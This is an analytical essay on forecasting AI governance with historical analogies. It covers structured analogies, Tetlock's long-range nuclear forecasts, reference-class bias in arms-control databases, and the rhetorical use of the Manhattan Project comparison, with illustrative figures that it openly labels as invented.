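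Merely imagining similar situations seems to do little to improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong asked some students to suppose there were 100 situations like the one described and say how often each outcome would occur. These students were right 33 percent of the time, the same as students who just picked an outcome. A forecaster probably needs to name real cases and find out how they ended.

### A worked example: inspecting data centres

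Suppose that a forecaster in late November 2026 wants to predict whether the United States and China will agree to inspect data centres by the end of 2030. The first step is to define the possible outcomes:

- **Inspections:** both governments sign an agreement that lets outside inspectors into data centres in both countries.
- **Limits only:** they sign an agreement that limits AI training or computing, but without inspections on site.
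- **No agreement:** they get no further than talks, hotlines and joint statements.

The forecaster then lists source cases and rates them. The ratings here are invented. In a real exercise, several experts would each supply their own cases.

| Source case | Main similarity | Main difference | Rating | Matched outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on anti-satellite weapons, 1978–89 | Inspections could expose secrets about a dual-use technology | Governments led development | 7 | No agreement |
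| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Rivals wanted to check each other's sites | The missiles had no civilian use | 6 | Inspections |
| SALT agreements, 1972 | Two rivals wanted to limit a race | Satellites could count missile silos | 4 | Limits only |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One side led in a new technology | It required international ownership | 3 | No agreement |

The anti-satellite talks have the highest rating, so the forecaster predicts no agreement. If the two countries then moved their military AI into separate buildings, civilian data centres would be less sensitive to inspect. The forecaster would raise the missile treaty's rating from 6 to 8, making it the closest case, and would predict inspections instead.

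Adding up the ratings for each outcome gives a steadier answer. No agreement leads with 10 points before the change, ahead of inspections with 6 and limits with 4, and it still leads afterwards, when inspections has 8. But when Green and Armstrong added up all their experts' ratings for each conflict, they got only 39 percent right, compared with 46 percent when they used each expert's closest case. The more accurate rule is also more sensitive to a single rating, which is a good reason to use several experts.

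The experiment doesn't justify turning the original ratings into probabilities, such as a 30 percent chance of inspections because they got 6 of the 20 points. Green and Armstrong checked whether the method picked the right outcome, but not whether outcomes with 30 percent of the points happened 30 percent of the time.

The deadline is a bigger problem than the ratings. The United States and the Soviet Union opened formal talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981 and signed the treaty in December 1987, about six years later. The United States and China began their current dialogue on AI in September 2026, so a deadline at the end of 2030 allows a little over four years. The missile talks had not produced a treaty after that long. If the forecaster matches the cases by elapsed time, the missile case counts as no agreement, and raising its rating to 8 no longer changes the forecast.

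The SALT talks took only two and a half years, so that case still points to limits without inspections. The other three now point to no agreement, which is the better forecast for 2030. The experiment offers little help with this adjustment because its listed outcomes had no dates. Dates matter less for pay disputes, which usually end soon, but a forecast about regulation can predict the eventual law correctly and still miss its date by twenty years.

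### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasts over periods closer to those that matter for AI governance. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and support the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The forecasters gave probabilities but didn't record their reasoning, so the study tests expertise but can't show whether analogies helped.

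The researchers scored each forecast with the formula

error = (*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50 percent would score 0.25.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Average error, borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
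| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, nuclear weapons | 23% | 45% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, borders | 24% | 27% |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at predicting nuclear proliferation. Both groups overestimated the risk, as many earlier forecasters had, but specialists did so less. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation.

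The nuclear result depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that changed status. All three were obvious candidates when the forecasts began, because India had tested a device in 1974 and the other two had weapons programmes. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and gave probabilities in steps of 10 percent. About two thirds of their answers were zero.

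The study also found a common mistake that anyone forecasting AI treaties can check for. If the chance of an event in each five-year period stays at *p*, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* periods is

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 10 percent, this gives 19 percent over ten years and 41 percent over 25. Forecasters who gave a chance of 10 percent or more for the first five years usually raised it too little for the longer periods. Someone who gives inspections of data centres a 10 percent chance by 2031 and only 15 percent by 2051 implies that the chance per year falls sharply after 2031, and should have a reason for thinking so.

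Perhaps specialists did better on nuclear weapons because a bomb programme takes years and needs facilities that outsiders can watch, while a border can change after a sudden political collapse. AI governance includes both slow, visible processes and sudden events. The European Union spent more than three years passing its AI Act in public, but the American order restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026 came with almost no warning. Specialists may therefore have an advantage in forecasting legislation but very little with emergency orders.

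Researchers could get evidence well before 2050 on whether specialists in AI governance forecast better than well-informed generalists. They could ask both groups the same questions about 2027 and 2028, then compare their scores. In Tetlock's data, accuracy fell faster with time on the topic where specialists had no advantage in either short-range or long-range forecasts. If the AI governance specialists did no better on the questions about 2027 and 2028, there would be little reason to prefer their forecasts for 2050.

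## How the choice of cases biases a forecast

Two people can agree on every fact about past treaties and still give very different odds on an AI treaty if they count different treaties. This is the reference-class problem. A future event fits into many sets of past cases, each with its own base rate, and the historical record doesn't determine which set to use. For example, an agreement between the United States and China on inspecting data centres would be an arms control treaty, a deal between rivals, and a rule about a dual-use technology.

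### One database, several forecasts

Wan and colleagues based their warning about military AI on a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They sorted the agreements by how much oversight each has. At the strictest level, an independent body has the right to check what states report. At the next level, states report on themselves and nobody checks, and below that they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight.

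Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that governments will conclude at least one such agreement on AI within ten years. The counts cover agreements of every kind, so the forecaster has to assume what share of new ones would concern AI. The figure here is one in ten, and it is invented. None of those 19 agreements was about AI, so they offer no way to estimate it. If agreements arrive at random, at an average of *r* per decade, then

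P(at least one on AI) = 1 − e^(−0.1 × *r*)

| Period the forecaster counts | New verified agreements per decade | Chance of at least one on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 17 | 82% |
| 1990–2019 | 6.3 | 47% |
| 2010s | 2 | 18% |
| 2000–2019 | 1 | 10% |
| 2000s | 0 | 0% |

The last row is wrong, since ten years without an agreement don't make one impossible. The other rows are harder to dismiss. Lowering the assumed share to one in fifty reduces the 82 percent to 29 percent and the 10 percent to 2 percent, so the forecast still depends heavily on the choice of period.

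Recent events support the lower figures. The United States abandoned the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But new agreements may have become rarer partly because the old ones were still working. Governments that had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s didn't need another chemical weapons treaty in the 2000s. AI has no verified treaty yet, so the rate for 2000 to 2019 could be too low for AI.

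The number 17 also depends on what counts as independent verification. Wan and colleagues give the SALT agreements, the two main missile-reduction treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention as examples from their golden era. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention has an independent agency, while under the other agreements the superpowers checked each other. A stricter count, which might be much lower, would be better for estimating the chance of an IAEA for AI.

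Other researchers have selected different agreements from the same database. In September the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) used 31 of them to ask whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification, and scored each agreement on features such as how far inspectors can go and whether they need a request to visit. Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, kept only agreements from 1963 onwards, to test whether nuclear ones share a distinct design that could transfer to AI. Each selection may suit its question, but a base rate from one can't be assumed to hold for another.

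Even the full set of 128 supports more than one lesson. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs trust between rivals who are highly vulnerable to each other. According to an article on ratification that the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) published in June, the main constraint is domestic politics, and readers should watch changes of government and industry lobbying instead of summits. A forecaster who read only one of these works would probably follow different news depending on which one it was.

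### Famous treaties, failed talks and abandoned machines

Most people who list arms control treaties from memory will probably think of the NPT, the big missile treaties and the ban on chemical weapons, all of which have inspections. An estimate based on that list would put the share of treaties with oversight close to 100 percent. In the database, the share is a little over 60 percent, even when consultation alone counts as oversight.

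The 40 percent figure is also easy to misread. It is a share of agreements, although Wan and colleagues' heading applies it to "all regulated weapons". One weapon can come under several agreements. Chemical weapons, for example, come under both the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no inspectors, and the later Chemical Weapons Convention, which does. Some agreements also need little oversight. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, where each could see most of what the other was doing.

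A list of signed agreements leaves out the talks that failed, so a forecaster can't use it alone to estimate how likely an existing proposal is to succeed. Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers every agreement proposed since 1945, with the date of signature if there was one. To use invented figures, suppose one decade produced 17 agreements from 20 proposals and another produced 17 from 100. The success rates would be 85 percent and 17 percent, but the decades would look identical if we counted only signed agreements. Even a list of proposals misses schemes that diplomats never put forward because they expected a refusal, so the true success rate of ideas is lower still.

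Forecasters also forget technologies that people gave up. In the 1950s, American and Soviet engineers worked on nuclear-powered bombers. The United States cancelled its programme in 1961 without anyone having to negotiate a ban, since long-range missiles could by then do much of the job. If forecasters study only the technologies that became important, dangerous technologies will seem to spread unless a treaty stops them. Some military uses of AI may also disappear without a ban, because they prove unreliable or something cheaper replaces them.

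Less famous cases can change what people think about. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. Twelve people from business, politics and technology imagined two worlds in 2045 in which AI had made life much better, then worked out how society might have got there. To keep the exercise realistic, the organisers supplied three histories from the 19th and early 20th centuries. One was about machines that replaced workers, one was about the economic effects of technologies such as electricity, and one was about monopolies and also covered the American Food and Drug Act of 1906.

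The participants then discussed monopolies in the AI industry and more flexible regulation. If the organisers had handed out a history of nuclear weapons instead, the group might have focused on treaties and inspections. Nobody knows how much the histories influenced the discussion, because no second group did the exercise without them. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops formally test whether the history helps.

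### What one case can't settle

The failure of the Baruch Plan has several plausible explanations, and it may seem that a careful enough study could choose between them. The arithmetic is discouraging. Take two of them, that Stalin would have refused any plan and that states won't hand dangerous technology to an international owner. After learning that the plan failed, a forecaster should update as follows:

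new odds = old odds × P(failure if Stalin was the obstacle) ÷ P(failure if ownership was the obstacle)

Suppose failure is 95 percent likely under the first explanation and 90 percent likely under the second. A forecaster who initially considered the two equally probable would, after seeing a failure, raise the probability of the first only from 50 to 51 percent.

A second case helps decide between two explanations only if they predict different outcomes for it. The Baruch Plan may have failed because of Stalin or because it required international ownership. The 1987 missile treaty fits both explanations, because it succeeded under a different Soviet leader and didn't involve international ownership. Telling them apart would take a case where a Soviet leader after Stalin was offered international ownership on terms as serious as Baruch's, and no such offer was made.

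The burst of verified agreements in the 1990s has the same weakness. The Cold War ended, the Soviet Union collapsed, relations between the great powers improved, and the United States became much stronger than any rival, all within a few years. Wan and colleagues' explanation fits the period well, but several others would also fit it well.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Hindsight makes the actual outcome look as if it had always been the likely one. Reading what people expected at the time is one way to resist this. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that days after Hiroshima the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, argued that without a powerful international body in charge of the bomb, humanity's end was only a matter of time. A book of essays with the same title as her piece, "One World or None", became a bestseller in 1946. Einstein and Oppenheimer contributed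 to it.

No such body took charge, and no nuclear war has followed. According to Digi24, LaRoche and Panda argue in their *Foreign Affairs* essay that the comparison with AI can make nuclear control look more successful than it has been. A forecaster misled in this way could easily conclude that the weaker arrangements governments settled for were good enough, and that similar ones would do for AI.

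How much do eighty peaceful years prove? If the chance of nuclear war were the same 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be

0.99⁸⁰ = 45 percent

At 3 percent a year it would be 9 percent. The record is therefore decent evidence against a very high annual risk, but weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent, which most people would consider alarming. The Nation adds that if the worst had happened, there might be nobody left to say that Kirchwey was right. We can study only histories in which somebody survived.

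A forecaster should be careful about entering nuclear weapons in a table as a governance success. It is safer to record what happened, such as the fact that ten states have built the bomb, and to judge separately whether nuclear governance works.

### Counting one event several times

The 17 agreements of the 1990s look like a large sample. But most of the governments involved were responding to the same political change, and some of the agreements might not have existed without others. If every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, then *n* cases carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

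effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With 17 agreements and an invented correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.9.

Dependence also changes the probability, even when the average rate stays the same. The 47 percent in the table assumes that every decade is alike. Suppose instead that the next decade has a one-in-three chance of resembling the 1990s and a two-in-three chance of resembling the two decades after them. The chance of a verified AI agreement is then

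(1/3 × 82%) + (2/3 × 10%) = 34 percent

This estimate is lower because a favourable decade would produce many agreements at once and the others almost none. Learning whether relations between Washington and Beijing are entering a favourable period would therefore change the estimate much more than finding a few extra treaties to count, so it would be the best use of a forecaster's effort.

Some precedents were also modeled on earlier ones. The scientists who called for limits on editing human embryos followed the steps of the recombinant DNA pause, and the campaigners against cluster munitions had watched the landmine treaty succeed. Someone who lists all four cases as separate proof that restraint works is partly double-counting. The later cases do show that people can apply a model from one problem to another, but that is a different claim.

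### When the best parallel changes

Events since 2025 support Hatz's worry that the best nuclear parallel for AI governance keeps changing. Altman pointed to the IAEA in 2023, but the incident channel of September 2026 more closely resembles the 1963 hotline. The IAEA may become the better parallel if governments move from discussing accidents to limiting AI training.

People also disagree about what AI is like now. Schwab's study describes it as a field in which states lead development. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* takes nearly the opposite view, calling the building of the bomb and the development of AI "polar opposites" because the US government started and oversaw the whole bomb effort. Mint's description fits the leading American companies better, but its objection to the comparison would be much weaker if governments took those companies over.

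A forecast for 2035 should therefore include a forecast of what AI will be like by then. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that states will be running the leading projects by 2035, and that the chance of a verified agreement is 25 percent if they are and 10 percent if they are not.

P(agreement) = (0.3 × 25%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 14.5 percent

Someone who considers only the companies of 2026 would say 10 percent, and someone who treats AI as a state weapons project would say 25 percent.

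### The Manhattan Project as an argument

Even a forecaster with no stake in the answer can make the errors described so far. Many of the people who choose analogies for AI do have a stake, and the clearest example is the analogy to the Manhattan Project. In her September 2026 article, Gibbons lists three parts of the nuclear comparison that still need more analysis: the Manhattan Project, who controls the technology, and how to keep it safe.

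The comparison with the Manhattan Project appeals to people who want the government to mobilise. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the congressional commission's 2024 recommendation as emphasising a centralised, state-led effort. In July 2025 Energy Secretary Wright repeated the comparison and connected it to a revival of nuclear power to supply the electricity. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* discusses a presidential order that invoked the project, and argues that the comparison implies a conflict urgent enough to justify extraordinary measures. It points out that the United States is competing with China but isn't at war with it.

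Some people who tell this story stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that some believe it sincerely, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

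The lesson an advocate draws from the Manhattan Project depends on where they start and end the story. If it ends in August 1945, a country organised a huge effort, got the bomb first and won the war, which supports a sprint. Continuing to 1949 adds the Soviet test, which ended the lead after four years and supports a warning that leads don't last. Starting in 1939 adds the letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by Szilárd and signed by Einstein, which indicated that Germany might be building atomic bombs. Germany never came close, and Gibbons notes that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret. This version supports a warning about racing an opponent who isn't really competing.

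The National Interest (2025) says that although the U.S. administration is "enamored of the analogy", China is the country applying the project's lessons to AI.

Gibbons is selective too. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful for highlighting the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility, as American presidents have over a nuclear launch and company heads have over the release of a model. She then notes that a president can be impeached, whereas executives answer to investors, and she contrasts the strict custody of nuclear weapons with companies' need to spread their products widely. These are good points, and they all support her case for more oversight. Someone who wanted less oversight could cite the rapid development of the bomb from 1942 to 1945 and omit the strict custody.

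An advocate with a stake in the analogy can still be right, so the stake alone isn't a good reason to reject it, though it is a reason to look for the cases the advocate left out. The Manhattan framing hasn't been a good prediction so far. By late November 2026 private companies were still building the leading models and most of their own data centres, and the controls requested of them in the White House accord of September were voluntary.

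### Why forecasters still need history

Even with these errors, a forecast is easier to check when it names its precedents. A forecaster who gives a 15 percent chance of an AI treaty without naming a past case is still assuming something about how governments behave, and that assumption usually comes from cases the forecaster half remembers. Naming those cases lets other people object that one is unsuitable or that an important one is missing.

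A second defence comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which argues that lawmakers need evidence about harms that haven't happened yet, and that historical comparison can help provide it, along with modelling and simulation. The report uses the example of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented what they knew while governments were deciding how to regulate them, but states that it isn't suggesting AI companies have the same motives.

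That disclaimer is honest, but it doesn't remove the bias. Oil and tobacco are well-known cases because their companies misled the public. To estimate how often industries hide their risks, a forecaster would also need cases of industries that reported them promptly, which are less interesting and harder to find. The two examples do show that companies can hide risks and that this can delay rules for a long time, which may be enough to argue for disclosure laws.

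A little evidence also suggests that historical cases improve judgement about AI. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test for automated policy analysis, includes a task of identifying the type of governance failure in a case. Adding historical examples from outside AI raised accuracy on new cases from 75 to 83 percent. Matching cases by how the failure worked also did much better than matching them by surface resemblance. However, the task has no independent set of correct answers, and recognising a type of failure is easier than predicting whether and when a government will act.

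### Making the choice of cases visible

The simplest remedy is to write down the rule for choosing cases before looking up how they ended. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which evaluates current AI governance, is a useful model because it lists the conditions each case had to meet. It also explains that it includes a weak arrangement covering the most capable AI systems because leaving it out would bias the sample towards formal regulation. It discloses that it leaves out China's rules because the author couldn't read enough Chinese, so readers know that its conclusions may not hold for China.

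Using several cases helps most when they support different forecasts. The structured analogies method encourages this by having each expert list as many cases as possible. A forecaster who finds only supporting cases probably hasn't looked long enough. For the AI agreement, publishing the full range of 10 to 82 percent, with a reason for settling on 34, would be better than publishing 34 percent alone.

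The forecaster should also list the ways in which AI differs from each case and say whether each difference raises or lowers the estimate. For example, the lack of any existing AI treaty raises the chance of a new one compared with the 2000s, while the danger of exposing company secrets to a rival lowers it. If every difference moves the estimate in the direction the forecaster already favoured, the list is probably biased.

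The forecast then needs a date and a probability so that someone can score it. Suppose three people estimate the probability of a verified AI agreement by the end of 2036, each using a different one of the three ways of counting. We score them with the squared error from Tetlock's study, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if there is an agreement | Score if there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 82%, from the 1990s | 0.03 | 0.67 |
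| 34%, from the mixture of decades | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 10%, from 2000–2019 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Whatever happens, one of the extreme forecasts will look best, so a single question can't show who chose cases well. Testing that would take many questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether China will adopt its draft export rules by the end of 2027, or whether the EU will postpone its high-risk rules again. Forecasters would also have to record which cases they based each answer on, so that scorers could compare sets of cases as well as forecasters.

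Even then, twenty questions wouldn't be twenty independent tests. If relations between Washington and Beijing broke down, every forecast that relied on their cooperation would fail at once, and the forecasters who had picked gloomy cases would look wise because of that one event. Scorers can limit this by including questions that don't depend on the two governments, such as what US states will require of AI companies or how soon open models will catch up with closed ones.
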